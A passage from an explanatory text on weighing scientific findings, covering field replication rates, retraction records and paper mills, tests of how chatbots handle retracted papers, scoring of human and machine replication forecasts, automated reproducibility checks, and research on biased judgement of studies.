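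The range within medicine is even wider. At z = 1.96, the chance that an estimate has the correct direction is 85% for results in clinical trial registries, 90% for Cochrane trials and 97% for p-values that a computer program collected from biomedical articles. The p-value collection has the highest figure but is also one of the most selective. Van Zwet and colleagues estimate that a non-significant result was only 15% as likely as a significant one to appear in it, compared with 82% for Cochrane. The 97% therefore depends heavily on the model's correction for missing results.

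A critic of economics can quote the 29.7% and a defender the 96%. An assistant should choose the measure that fits the user's question, then use the narrowest collection of studies that is large enough and reported honestly enough to trust. If a doctor asks about a phase 3 drug trial, it should base its answer on phase 3 trials. If an official asks what a training programme would achieve, it should say that the programme probably helps, but that the published benefit may be about twice the real one.

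## What retraction records can and cannot show

A field's retraction rate is a poor measure of how many of its claims are true. This makes it a poor substitute for a replication rate, even though every field has a retraction record and some, like chemistry, have no measured replication rate. The retraction of a particular paper is much stronger evidence about that paper's claims, but assistants often miss it.

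A retraction is a notice from a publisher that readers should no longer rely on a paper. The paper usually stays online, labeled as retracted. Publishers retract papers for serious errors or for misconduct, such as inventing data or copying text. They can also issue a correction for a smaller mistake, or an expression of concern to warn readers during an investigation.

### Counts by field, publisher and country

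Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks retractions, built the most comprehensive public database of them, and Crossref, which registers scholarly publications, now maintains it. *The Universal Law of Academic Capital* (2026) puts the database's total at more than 65,000 by mid-2026. Zhou, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Academic Integrity*, used a different database and counted over 14,000 retraction notices in 2023, a record, then over 10,000 in 2024 and over 9,000 in 2025.

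These are still a tiny share of all papers. Of nearly 42 million articles published between 2000 and 2024, publishers had retracted about 0.12%, though the rate varied widely by field:

| Field | Retractions per 10,000 articles |
|---|---|
| All fields | 11.8 |
| Physics | 3.5 |
| Clinical and life sciences | 14.7 |
| Electrical engineering and computer science | 34.0 |
| Human-computer interaction (a single topic) | 899 |

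Publishers have retracted 47% of the 2022 articles on human-computer interaction. Almost 94% of the topic's retractions involved fake peer review, in which the reports recommending publication did not come from independent experts.

Publishers differ even more than broad fields do. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) analysed 46,087 retractions from the Retraction Watch database. The table shows six of the ten publishers.

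| Publisher | Retractions | Per 10,000 articles | Median delay before retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindawi | 11,486 | 320.0 | 480 days |
| IEEE | 10,094 | 17.7 | 41 days |
| Springer Nature | 7,534 | 9.1 | 643 days |
| Elsevier | 6,520 | 4.0 | 558 days |
| PLoS | 1,080 | 26.8 | 1,568 days |
| ACM | 354 | 5.7 | 189 days |

Hindawi published less than 1% of the ten publishers' articles but accounts for 25% of their retractions. Most of these date from 2022 and 2023, around the time that Wiley bought the company and investigated its journals. The retracted papers came mainly from paper mills, which sell papers to researchers who need publications. About 92% of the notices cite problems with the results or conclusions, and 77% cite concerns about peer review. Many of the papers had been in print for a year or more when they were retracted, so anyone who had judged Hindawi by its retractions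 in 2021 would have missed the problem.

Authors with Chinese affiliations appear on 65% of the retracted papers, compared with 9% for India and 7% for the United States. Chinese institutions produced about 16.5% of the ten publishers' output, so their share of retractions is roughly four times their share of papers. However, 64% of the Chinese retractions come from Hindawi and IEEE, which retracted papers in bulk. Even counting those, publishers have retracted only about 0.4% of papers from China. An assistant that trusted a paper less because of its authors' country would be using a crude reference class when it could look at the paper itself.

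### How paper mills work and how fast they are growing

In August 2025, Richardson, Hong and colleagues published *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, which tried to measure the growth of paper mills. They combined experts' lists of suspected paper-mill articles into a set of 32,786. The experts had usually found these articles by searching for text or images that recur across supposedly unrelated papers. The number of suspected articles doubled every 1.5 years, while the number of retracted articles doubled every 3.3 years and the number of all publications every 15 years. At those rates, six years would bring 16 times as many suspected paper-mill articles, about 3.5 times as many retractions and about a third more publications.

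Some of this growth may come from better detection. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that if investigators search harder each year, they will find more fakes even if the mills' output stays the same. They add that most experts think the vast majority of paper-mill articles remain undetected, so the lists probably undercount these articles even if they exaggerate the growth.

Detected fakes often stay in the literature too. Richardson and colleagues mapped 2,213 articles that readers had flagged for sharing images with other articles. If two papers present the same image as the result of different experiments, at least one of them describes work that was not done. Journals had retracted only 34% of the flagged articles.

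Some editors seem to have helped problem papers get published. At the journal *PLOS ONE*, the team identified 45 editors who had accepted unusually many problem papers or whose own papers went unusually often to other suspect editors. These 45 handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30% of those it later retracted. A paper handled by one of them was about 33 times as likely to be retracted as any other, although that figure is partly circular because the team used retractions to identify some of the editors.

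Paper mills and the brokers who place their papers can also change journals quickly. One business, ARDA, advertised guaranteed publication in 14 journals in January 2018 and 86 in March 2024. When Scopus, a large index of journals, dropped several of them for poor quality, ARDA replaced them with others. One of its listed journals, on HIV/AIDS care, published an article about roasting hazelnuts. A user can spot that mismatch without statistics, but a fake cancer paper in a cancer journal is much harder to recognise.

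### Why more retractions can mean fewer false claims

The best case for taking retraction rates seriously comes from Richardson and colleagues' comparison of six subfields of RNA biology. In all six, journals corrected between 1.5% and 2.5% of papers, which suggests that readers checked them about equally often. Retractions ranged from about 0.1% of papers on CRISPR gene editing to a peak of about 4% of papers on microRNAs and cancer. Differences in scrutiny probably can't explain a gap that large, so paper mills seem to have targeted some subfields more than others. But corrections mostly fix honest mistakes, so correction rates don't measure how many people were searching for fakes.

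Comparisons of whole fields have no such control, and Zhou and colleagues caution that a high retraction rate may reflect a community that is good at catching unreliable papers. *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions* (Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues, 2025) attributes differences between fields and countries to scrutiny and ease of retraction as well as to research practices. In research on non-coding RNA, readers have flagged over 9,000 articles on PubPeer, a website for commenting on published papers, but journals have retracted only about 3,000. Zhou and colleagues also mention cardiac stem cell research, where fraud is well known but the expected wave of retractions never came.

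Retraction rates also depend on publishers' policies. ACM, a professional society for computer scientists, describes its threshold for retraction as "extremely high". Of its 354 retractions, 347 came in a single quarter of 2021, after problems with peer review at two conferences, so its rate mostly reflects one incident. In Retraction Watch's *Elsevier retracts the least and reinstates the most, new analysis finds* (2026), Oppenlaender says the differences between publishers reflect editorial cultures and detection strategies, "not just different levels of misconduct".

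Retractions also arrive late. Clarivate, which runs the Web of Science index, put the journal *Bioengineered* on hold in 2024 and removed it in May 2025. The publisher was still working through suspected paper-mill articles in October 2026, when it retracted another 119, according to Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026). Such delays make a field's retraction rate unstable. A 2024 analysis put the rate at 1.7 per 10,000 in physics and 17.4 in electrical engineering and computer science. Zhou and colleagues' newer figures are about twice as high for both, but that doesn't mean physics became half as reliable in two years.

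Policing can reverse a ranking of fields. Suppose, for example, that two fields have each published 10,000 papers and that every fabricated paper makes a false claim.

| | Well-policed field | Poorly policed field |
|---|---|---|
| Honest papers with false claims | 2,900 | 4,600 |
| Fabricated papers | 100 | 400 |
| Share of fabricated papers that journals retract | 80% | 5% |
| Retractions | 80 (0.8%) | 20 (0.2%) |
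| False claims among the remaining papers | 2,920 of 9,920 (29%) | 4,980 of 9,980 (50%) |

The well-policed field has four times as many retractions but far fewer false claims. An assistant that treated a high retraction rate as a sign of unreliability would trust the wrong field. It would also penalise the well-policed field for removing bad papers, even though strict policing may be why fewer people submit fabricated work there.

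Most false claims come from honest studies that nobody has grounds to retract, so they would remain in the literature even if publishers retracted every paper they should. About half of the papers in SCORE failed to replicate, whereas no broad field in Zhou and colleagues' data has a retraction rate above 0.34%. If a field had both of those rates, and every paper retracted from it was one that would fail to replicate, publishers would still have retracted fewer than one in a hundred such papers.

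The lack of a retraction adds almost nothing to a paper's credibility. Suppose publishers retract 0.5% of papers with false claims and 0.05% of papers with true ones. Learning that a paper has not been retracted should then raise credence in its claim from 0.49 to only 0.491.

### What a retraction means for the claim

How far the user should lower their credence in a retracted paper's claim depends on the reason for the retraction. The most common reasons in Oppenlaender's data are concerns about the results or conclusions (39% of retractions), third-party involvement (36%), plagiarism (31%), concerns about data (26%) and concerns about peer review (23%). The percentages add up to more than 100 because many notices give several reasons.

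Take the anagram study again. With a prior of 0.1 and a likelihood ratio of 4, its result raised the credence that goal-writing helps to 0.31. A retraction could change that in several ways:

- Invented data: the study provides no evidence, so the credence returns to about 0.1. It shouldn't fall to zero, because goal-writing might still help.
- A serious error: the effect depends on the error. If someone had swapped the labels of the two groups, the corrected data would show that goal writers did worse, and the credence should fall below 0.1.
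- Plagiarism: if the researchers copied a genuine study, the original still supports the claim and the credence can stay at 0.31. But the copy is not a second study, and counting it as one would wrongly raise the credence to 0.64.
- Fake peer review: the data could be real, but no independent expert checked them, and someone who faked the reviews may have faked the results. Without other evidence, the user should give the study little weight.

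In The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*, a researcher commenting on a test of ChatGPT makes the same point about plagiarism, that the information in the paper may still be valid. By contrast, *Nature*'s notice for a paper on near-ambient superconductivity concerns the evidence itself. It states that the paper misdescribed where the materials came from and how the team took its measurements, and it mentions doubts about the electrical resistance data. Those problems remove the paper's support for its claim, but they don't show that superconductivity under such conditions is impossible.

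Some retraction notices don't give a reason. The database lists 9,526 IEEE retractions with little or no information about the cause. In these cases, an assistant should report the retraction, say that the reason is unknown, and treat the study as unreliable until someone explains what went wrong.

### Whether assistants notice retractions

For *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?* (2025), Thelwall, Lehtisaari, Katsirea and two colleagues chose 217 papers that had attracted a lot of public attention and that journals had retracted or readers had seriously questioned. They asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to assess the quality of each paper 30 times. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and many of the papers received scores at or near "internationally excellent" or "world leading".

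The model might have known about the retractions but not mentioned them, since the question was about quality. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) therefore asked three models directly whether papers had been retracted. He gave the models, which could not search the web, the titles and abstracts of 161 of the retracted papers, all retracted early enough for the models to have learned about it in training. GPT OSS 120B recognised 18% as retracted, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 12%. The models often justified a wrong answer by pointing out that the abstract didn't mention a retraction.

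The models wrongly flagged papers in good standing in only 28 of about 49,000 answers, but retractions are also rare. If a user asked a model about 100,000 papers chosen at random, of which 120 had been retracted, the average detection rate of 15% would give about 18 correct warnings. The model would also wrongly flag about 57 other papers, so about three in four warnings would be false. The real proportion would probably be higher, because Thelwall tested famous retractions that the models had the best chance of knowing. Some of the false alarms in the test included an invented retraction notice.

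The models cannot make up for this by reading the papers closely. When Thelwall prompted them to find clear errors in articles from eight journals, Gemma reported errors in at least 97% of the articles from each journal.

Chatbots also seem to judge papers by their authors. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a 2025 test by Konradin Metze and colleagues. They gave 21 chatbots a list that included 50 retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, the German researcher with the most retractions, 50 of his papers still in good standing, and 32 by other people named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's other papers, compared with about 4.5% of his namesakes' papers. Suspicion of Boldt's work is reasonable, but the chatbots were guessing whether a publisher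 had retracted each paper, which is a matter of record.

Tools that can search do better, though not reliably. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, published in May 2026, tested the free versions of nine tools between June and September 2025. For each of 15 retracted papers, they asked for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles, a summary of the paper, whether it had been retracted and why. They counted how often a tool got all five answers right:

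| Tool | Papers with five correct answers, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 |
| Claude 3.5 | 7 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 6 |
| Perplexity | 5 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 |
| SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus | 0 each |

The three tools at the bottom are designed for research. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that several of them may rely on databases that miss recent retractions. The scoring was strict, since a tool that called a paper "heavily criticized" but not retracted got no credit.

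*AI misuse of retracted literature* (Yao, Gu and colleagues, 2025) described the conclusions of 93 retracted stem cell papers to three models and asked which study had reached each one. ChatGPT 4o based 74 of its answers on retracted papers and recognised the retraction in 46 of those. Grok 3 recognised it in 32 of its 69 such answers. DeepSeek-v3 used only one retracted paper, but mainly because it invented references in 82 of its 93 answers, so a low number of retracted citations is not always a good sign.

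A system can also look careful only because retractions are rare. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score that penalises AI research systems for relying on retracted papers without a warning. The paper estimates that a system citing broadly from the literature could often score about 0.998 out of 1 without checking anything. Developers would learn more by testing systems on disputed topics and on subjects that paper mills target.

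All the models in these tests are more than a year old, and some companies have changed their products. An article archived by the AI Incident Database reports that Consensus now uses retraction data from several sources, including Retraction Watch, and that Elicit, another research tool, removes papers that a scholarly catalogue lists as retracted. Removing retracted papers keeps them out of summaries, but it doesn't help a user who has already found one and wants to know whether to believe it. That user needs the assistant to look up the paper in the Retraction Watch database, which is free to use, and explain what the retraction notice means for the claim.

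## Whether forecasters and machines can beat the field rate

When an assistant gives a finding a 49% chance of replicating, researchers can score that forecast once they have run the replication. Such scores show that using a field rate instead of taking claims at face value improves accuracy a great deal. Judging each paper separately has added much less so far, whether people or machines did the judging.

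### What the Brier score measures

The Brier score, the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes, breaks down into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

Uncertainty describes how hard the findings are to predict. It equals r(1 − r), where r is the share of findings that replicate, and is highest, at 0.25, when half of them do. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separates the findings that replicate from those that fail. To calculate it, statisticians group the findings that received the same forecast, square the gap between each group's replication rate and the overall rate, and average the result over all findings. Calibration error is the squared gap between each group's forecast and its replication rate, averaged the same way.

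Suppose five of ten findings replicated, so the uncertainty is 0.25. A forecaster gave five of them a 0.9 chance of replicating, and four did. The forecaster gave the other five a 0.3 chance, and one did. The two groups' replication rates, 80% and 20%, are each 0.3 away from the overall rate, so the resolution is 0.3² = 0.09. Both forecasts were 0.1 too high, so the calibration error is 0.1² = 0.01. The Brier score is 0.25 − 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.17.

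A forecaster who gives every finding the same probability does not separate them and so has a resolution of zero. The flat field discount can therefore improve an assistant's score only by reducing its calibration error.

### Scoring the policies on SCORE's papers

Tyner and colleagues retested 164 papers, of which 49.3% replicated. Suppose an assistant took these papers at face value and gave every claim a credence of 0.95. Its squared error would be 0.05², or 0.0025, for each paper that replicated and 0.95², or 0.9025, for each one that failed. The average would be 0.493 × 0.0025 + 0.507 × 0.9025, or about 0.459.

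| Credence given to each claim | Uncertainty | Resolution | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.209 | 0.459 |
| The overall rate, 0.493 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |
| The rate for the paper's discipline | 0.250 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.248 |

Switching from 0.95 to the overall rate cuts the score almost in half. But a constant forecast of 0.5 scores exactly 0.25, so knowing SCORE's 49.3% rate is almost no better than always guessing 0.5. Knowing the rate helps more in fields where it is far from a half. In the Brazilian laboratory project, where 20% of the experiments replicated, a constant 0.5 would score 0.25 and a constant 0.2 would score 0.16.

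Using each discipline's own rate hardly helps. The score within a discipline is again r(1 − r), which is 0.244 for economics, 0.233 for education and between 0.249 and 0.250 for the other four. The average, weighted by the number of papers, is 0.2476, which is 0.0024 better than the score from the overall rate. A larger improvement would be expected by chance alone. Sorting the 164 papers into six arbitrary groups, say by the first letter of the author's surname, and giving each group its own rate would improve the score by about 5/164 × 0.25, or 0.0076, on average.

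The discipline rates also have an advantage because they are scored on the same papers used to calculate them. On new papers, they could easily score worse than the overall rate. If all six disciplines have the same underlying rate, the errors from estimating six rates separately would make the discipline rates score about 0.0076 worse.

All of these scores use replication as the outcome, which is different from whether the effect exists. If the outcome were whether the effect exists, the ranking of the policies would depend on how many of the claims are true. A constant forecast scores better the closer it is to the share of true claims, so 0.49 beats 0.95 only if that share is below 72%. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, combined each SCORE original with its replication, using methods that correct for bias in the original. Depending on the method, the combined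 evidence was strong enough to reject "no effect" in 59% to 81% of pairs. These percentages are not the share of true claims, and they fall on both sides of 72%, so they don't show which forecast is better.

### What people can predict

To beat the flat field discount, a forecaster needs resolution, the ability to distinguish findings that will replicate from those that won't. A common measure of this is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that the forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen finding that replicated than to a randomly chosen one that failed. Perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The flat field discount also scores 0.5, because it gives every finding the same probability. The AUC depends only on the ranking, so a forecaster could have a perfect AUC and still be very overconfident.

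*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares two attempts to forecast the replicability of 3,000 social science papers. Replication Markets ran surveys and prediction markets in which people traded contracts tied to the result of a replication, so the price served as a probability. RepliCATS had small groups hold structured discussions of each paper, then combined their estimates mathematically. On the 37 papers with high-powered replications, both methods had a median AUC of 0.76, which means each ranked a finding that replicated above one that failed about three times in four. With only 37 outcomes, the true figure could plausibly be from about 0.6 to 0.9.

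Forecasts for famous findings have been less accurate. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) asked researchers whether 28 well-known findings in social psychology and decision making would replicate when students at the University of Hong Kong repeated the experiments. The forecasters read the original articles and the replication plans, filled in a survey, and then traded in prediction markets for two weeks with $50 each. Sixteen of the 28 findings replicated (57%). The markets and the survey each predicted 18 outcomes correctly, only two more than someone would get by answering "yes" every time.

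The markets had a Brier score of 0.22 and the survey 0.24. A forecaster who knew the 57% replication rate in advance and applied it to every finding would have scored 0.245. The markets therefore had some ability to distinguish findings that would replicate from those that wouldn't, but their average price of 0.70 was too optimistic, which worsened their score. Earlier markets had overestimated replication by 14 percentage points on average. Subtracting that from every price in the new markets would have improved their score to about 0.20.

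People without specialist training can do almost as well. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, 233 people without a PhD in psychology predicted whether 27 high-profile findings would replicate. They were right 59% of the time, and 67% when the researchers also told them how strong the original evidence was. The table compares these figures with other human forecasts. The projects used different findings, so small differences between rows mean little.

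| Forecasters | Findings | Correct yes-or-no calls |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 27 | 59% |
| Laypeople told the strength of the evidence | 27 | 67% |
| Researchers' survey, classic findings | 28 | 64% |
| Researchers' markets, classic findings | 28 | 64% |
| Researchers' surveys, earlier projects | Four projects | 66% |
| Researchers' markets, earlier projects | Four projects | 73% |
| repliCATS | 37 | 68% |
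| Replication Markets | 37 | 73% |

The laypeople's improvement suggests that much of what an expert can predict can be predicted from the statistics. A rule based on the p-value alone supports this. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021), the source of the table's figures for earlier projects, pooled four sets of forecasts. Chandrashekar and colleagues report that 74% of the findings in that pool with an original p-value below 0.005 replicated, compared with 28% of the significant findings with higher p-values. This yes-or-no rule had a correlation of 0.46 with the outcomes, compared with 0.58 for market prices.

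If half the findings fell on each side of the line, as the correlation roughly implies, a forecaster who gave the stronger half a 0.74 chance of replicating and the weaker half 0.28 would score about 0.197. This overstates the rule's accuracy, since the two rates come from the outcomes it would be predicting. But Vu and Faridani's model, a more careful version that turns each p-value into a probability, also did about as well as the markets. An assistant can read a p-value instantly, whereas a market needs dozens of traders and two weeks.

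### Early machine forecasts

Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, describe three AI systems from the SCORE programme. The teams had few replication results to learn from, so they designed the systems to predict what human experts would say about a claim. The systems matched the spread of the experts' judgements modestly well. But they failed to separate the claims that replicated from those that didn't, so they were no better than a field rate for estimating the probability that an individual paper would replicate.

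In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) trained algorithmic traders on 402 earlier replications, using 41 features of each paper, such as its test statistics, its authors' records and its journal. In April 2023 the algorithms traded in a market on 30 SCORE claims, once alone and once alongside researchers from the relevant field. SCORE had not yet published the outcomes, so nobody could look them up.

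Trading alone, the algorithms priced all 30 claims between 0.61 and 0.76, in effect predicting that every one would replicate. Seventeen did. The prices were close to a flat field rate set too high, and their Brier score works out at 0.249. When people traded too, prices ranged much more widely, from 0.35 to 0.90, but the score improved only to 0.246, and the number of correct predictions fell from 17 to 16. Fifteen of the claims also had a market with only people, which scored 0.244 on those claims, compared with 0.258 for the mixed market and 0.262 for the algorithms alone.

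Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that mixed markets generally match or outperform algorithms alone, and this was true in four of the six disciplines by their measure of average error. But each discipline had only five claims, and forecasting 0.5 for all 30 claims would have scored 0.25. None of the markets gave an assistant much reason to abandon the field rate.

### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

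The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) reports the first round of a public competition in which teams could use any automated method, including large language models. The Center gave the teams hundreds of past replication outcomes to learn from and asked them to forecast 132 new claims from SCORE, whose replication outcomes were still unpublished. For each claim, the teams received details of the article, the text of the result and, where available, the effect size and p-value.

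All ten teams beat random numbers, which score about 0.33 on average, but none beat a constant forecast of 0.5 for every claim. About half of the claims replicated whether a team's forecasts for them were high or low, so any move away from 0.5 added calibration error without adding resolution.

The Center then released those 132 outcomes as training data and ran two more rounds. The table uses each team's best set of forecasts.

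| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams that beat 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Replication rate, top-rated fifth of claims | 4 points above the bottom fifth | 78% | 61% |
| Replication rate, bottom-rated fifth of claims | | 33% | 29% |

*Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a preprint covering the first two rounds, reports that the models' median AUC rose from 0.53 in Round 1 to 0.66 in Round 2, and their median share of correct calls from 51% to 63%. The median model was still well below the human forecasters' AUC of 0.76, which was measured on a different and smaller set of papers. The preprint describes the top models as level with or ahead of earlier attempts to predict the same claims, depending on the comparison.

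If replication rates fell evenly from 78% in the top fifth of claims to 33% in the bottom fifth, a perfectly calibrated model would have a Brier score of about 0.22. That misses the threshold set by the Center for Open Science, which wants models to score consistently below 0.20 before it would consider automated prediction a workable way to evaluate research.

The Round 1 teams surprisingly gained nothing from the p-values, even though a single cut-off had separated findings that replicated from those that didn't fairly well in the earlier projects. But SCORE's claims are more varied. The earlier projects consisted mainly of experiments, whereas many SCORE papers analyse large surveys, where small p-values are easier to obtain. The same p-value may therefore be a weaker sign of replicability in a survey, and the teams may have needed Round 1's outcomes to learn this.

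In Round 3, seven of the 15 teams again did worse than a constant prediction of 0.5. The Center for Open Science found that the models distinguished claims that replicated from those that didn't nearly as well as before, but were less well calibrated, especially on the claims they rated most likely to replicate. One possible reason is that the teams anchored on the rounds they had learned from, in which 52% and 55% of claims replicated, compared with 46% in Round 3. The Round 3 claims also came from a project on health behaviour instead of from SCORE.

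Anchoring can explain only a small part of the poor scores. If a team's forecasts were otherwise well calibrated but all 10 points too high, the error would add 0.1², or 0.01, to its Brier score. That is enough to make a team that would have scored 0.245 miss the benchmark, but several teams missed it by much more. The underlying rate also may not have changed, because a result of 46% from 41 claims is compatible with a true rate of about 32% to 61%. Even so, an assistant that applies one field's replication rate to another takes the same risk as these teams.

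Round 3 opened in April 2026, and stronger AI models have come out since. The Center said in August that a fuller analysis would follow in the autumn. A better model might well beat these scores, but nobody knows by how much, because the outcome of a replication depends partly on luck. Suppose 81% of SCORE's findings are true and the replications had a power of 0.6 to detect each true effect, which fits the 49% rate. A forecaster who knew exactly which findings were true, but nothing else, would score about 0.20. If instead 53% are true and the power was 0.9, which fits the rate equally well, the same forecaster would score about 0.06. The Center's target could therefore be close to the best possible score or far from it.

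For now, an assistant has little reason to give extreme forecasts. Between a fifth and two-fifths of the claims that the teams' best models rated highest failed to replicate, while about three in ten of the lowest-rated claims replicated. Forecasts for typical papers should mostly stay between about 0.25 and 0.8, unless the evidence is unusually strong or someone has already tried to replicate the finding.

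### Models that have already read the answer

A language model's training data may include the result of a replication. Testing the model on that replication then measures its memory as well as its judgement, a problem called contamination. A little contamination can make a model look far better than it is. Suppose a model has memorized the outcomes of three findings in ten and assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of the others. It would score 0.7 × 0.25, or 0.175, comfortably below the Center's target, even though it can't predict any outcome it hasn't memorized.

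*Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (Saynova, Hansson and colleagues, 2025) uses an approach that is open to this problem. The team had models play the participants instead of asking them for a forecast. In one classic experiment, people say whether they would travel 20 minutes to save $20, and more agree when the item is cheap than when it is expensive. The team collected 1,000 simulated responses from GPT-4o or a smaller open model, ran the usual statistical test, and treated a significant effect as a prediction that the finding would replicate.

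The 14 experiments came from Many Labs 2, a replication project that published its results in 2018, years before these models were released, so a model that gives the expected answer to a famous question may have learned it from descriptions of the experiment. Even with this possible help, the results were unremarkable. One small model, Mistral 7B, produced usable answers for 11 of the experiments at one setting and was right on 8 of them. Always predicting success would have been right on 7.

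Researchers can avoid contamination by testing models on unpublished outcomes, as the Center did. But each set of outcomes works only until it is published. SCORE's results are now public, so a new model may have been trained on them, and a high score on those papers would no longer show that it can forecast.

When a user asks about a particular paper, however, an assistant that knows the outcome of a replication should use it, because a direct replication is better evidence than any forecast. Relying on memory is risky because models that missed more than four-fifths of famous retractions could easily miss a failed replication or invent one. The assistant should search for replications of the anagram experiment before estimating the chance that one would succeed, and tell the user whether its answer comes from a replication or a forecast.

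### Checking the data instead of forecasting

An assistant can also rerun the analysis if the original data are available. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, tested this on 180 studies from SCORE. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 the paper, a one-sentence version of its claim and a dataset, and told it to write and run its own code without copying any statistics from the paper. The model analysed each study five times, at a maximum cost of $5 per run.

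It produced a usable effect size for 169 of the studies. In 80% of these it reached the same conclusion as the original researchers, but its effect size came within 0.05 standard deviations of the published one in only 24%, and within 0.2 in 50%. Two other models, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1, gave similar results. For some studies the original data were not available and the model analysed data from a replication instead, so mismatches in those studies are not evidence about the original analysis.

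For 82 of the studies, human analysts had already reanalysed the same claims:

| Compared with the published result | Claude Opus 4.7 | Human analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Same conclusion | 95% | 83% |
| Effect size within 0.05 standard deviations | 40% | 28% |
| Effect size within 0.2 standard deviations | 65% | 66% |

This does not make the model a better analyst. The human analysts could choose any defensible approach, while the model had instructions to test the specific claim and may have stayed closer to the paper's analysis. Its effect sizes correlated at 0.46 with the published ones but only 0.11 with those of the human analysts. If the original researchers made a questionable choice, a model that tends to make the same choice will not expose it.

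Contamination is possible here too, since the models could have read the papers in training. Holtdirk and colleagues asked the model to recall each effect size without the data, and flagged the studies where it came close. The main results were largely the same after they accounted for this. They acknowledge that training on a paper could still help a model choose the right analysis, even if it can't reproduce the numbers.

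Withholding most of the paper made little difference. With only the abstract and the data, the model came within 0.05 of the published effect size in 22% of studies, compared with 24% when it had the full text. An assistant could therefore give the user who pasted in the anagram abstract a useful check if the researchers had posted their data.

A successful check should barely change the assistant's credence, however, because it shows only that the result follows from the data. Suppose, with invented figures, that 97% of findings that would replicate pass such a check, as do 93% of those that would not. Passing would then raise the chance of replication from 0.49 to 0.50, while failing would lower it to 0.29. Automated checks are mainly useful for catching bad analyses, and the assistant should look at the reason for any failure before it adjusts its forecast. For example, if the anagram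 data gave p = 0.4 instead of 0.04, the published evidence would largely disappear.

Machines can already run such checks on a large scale. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, applied one to the published data and code of 4,452 articles from five economics journals. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices. The count includes any mismatch with the published findings, even if it doesn't affect a conclusion, so it doesn't show that 78% of the articles are wrong. An assistant that told users a paper had a discrepancy without describing it would cast doubt on most economics papers.

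People still seem to be needed for harder checks. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* reports an experiment in which 288 researchers in 103 teams tried to reproduce published results and find coding errors. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as a helper, and some left most of the work to it. Teams that left most of the work to ChatGPT did worse than teams that used it as a helper, and those did no better than teams without AI.

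Holtdirk and colleagues also warn that researchers could use the same tools to try many analyses and report the one they like, or could tailor papers to pass automated checks. Some problems also arise before the dataset an assistant receives is created. In *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026) report on 64 recent articles from a leading psychology journal. Teams could fully reproduce 58% of the articles from the researchers' final dataset but only 28% from the raw data, because they then also had to reconstruct how the researchers had cleaned the data and whom they had excluded. If the anagram researchers shared only a final spreadsheet of eighty students, an assistant could confirm the p-value of 0.04 but could not tell whether the experiment had begun with a hundred.

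## How people and governments use doubts about replication

People may cite a field's low replication rate only against findings they dislike. Psychologists have studied this kind of selective doubt by giving people research that supports or contradicts their views, and critics have accused companies and governments of it.

### Judging studies by their conclusions

Lord, Ross and Lepper reported the best-known experiment in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979). They surveyed 151 Stanford students about the death penalty and invited back 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One study compared neighbouring states with and without the death penalty, and the other compared murder rates before and after states adopted it. The researchers varied which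 method went with which conclusion, so a preference for the better design could not alone explain either side's judgments.

Both sides thought the study they agreed with was better conducted and more convincing. When the researchers asked how their views had changed, both sides said they held their original positions more strongly.

Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the experiment online and got much the same pattern:

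| Average, in points on scales from −8 to 8 | Original, 48 students | Repeat, 118 people |
|---|---|---|
| How much better conducted supporters thought the pro-deterrence study was | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| How much better conducted opponents thought the anti-deterrence study was | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Supporters' estimate of their own shift in favour of the death penalty | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Opponents' estimate of their own shift against it | 1.7 | 3.1 |

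The bias in people's ratings replicated well, but the more famous conclusion, that mixed evidence pushes the two sides' views further apart, has replicated less well. Everyone in the original experiment read both studies, so there was no comparison group, and people may be poor judges of how much their own views have changed. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured people's views before and after the reading found that they had moved further apart.

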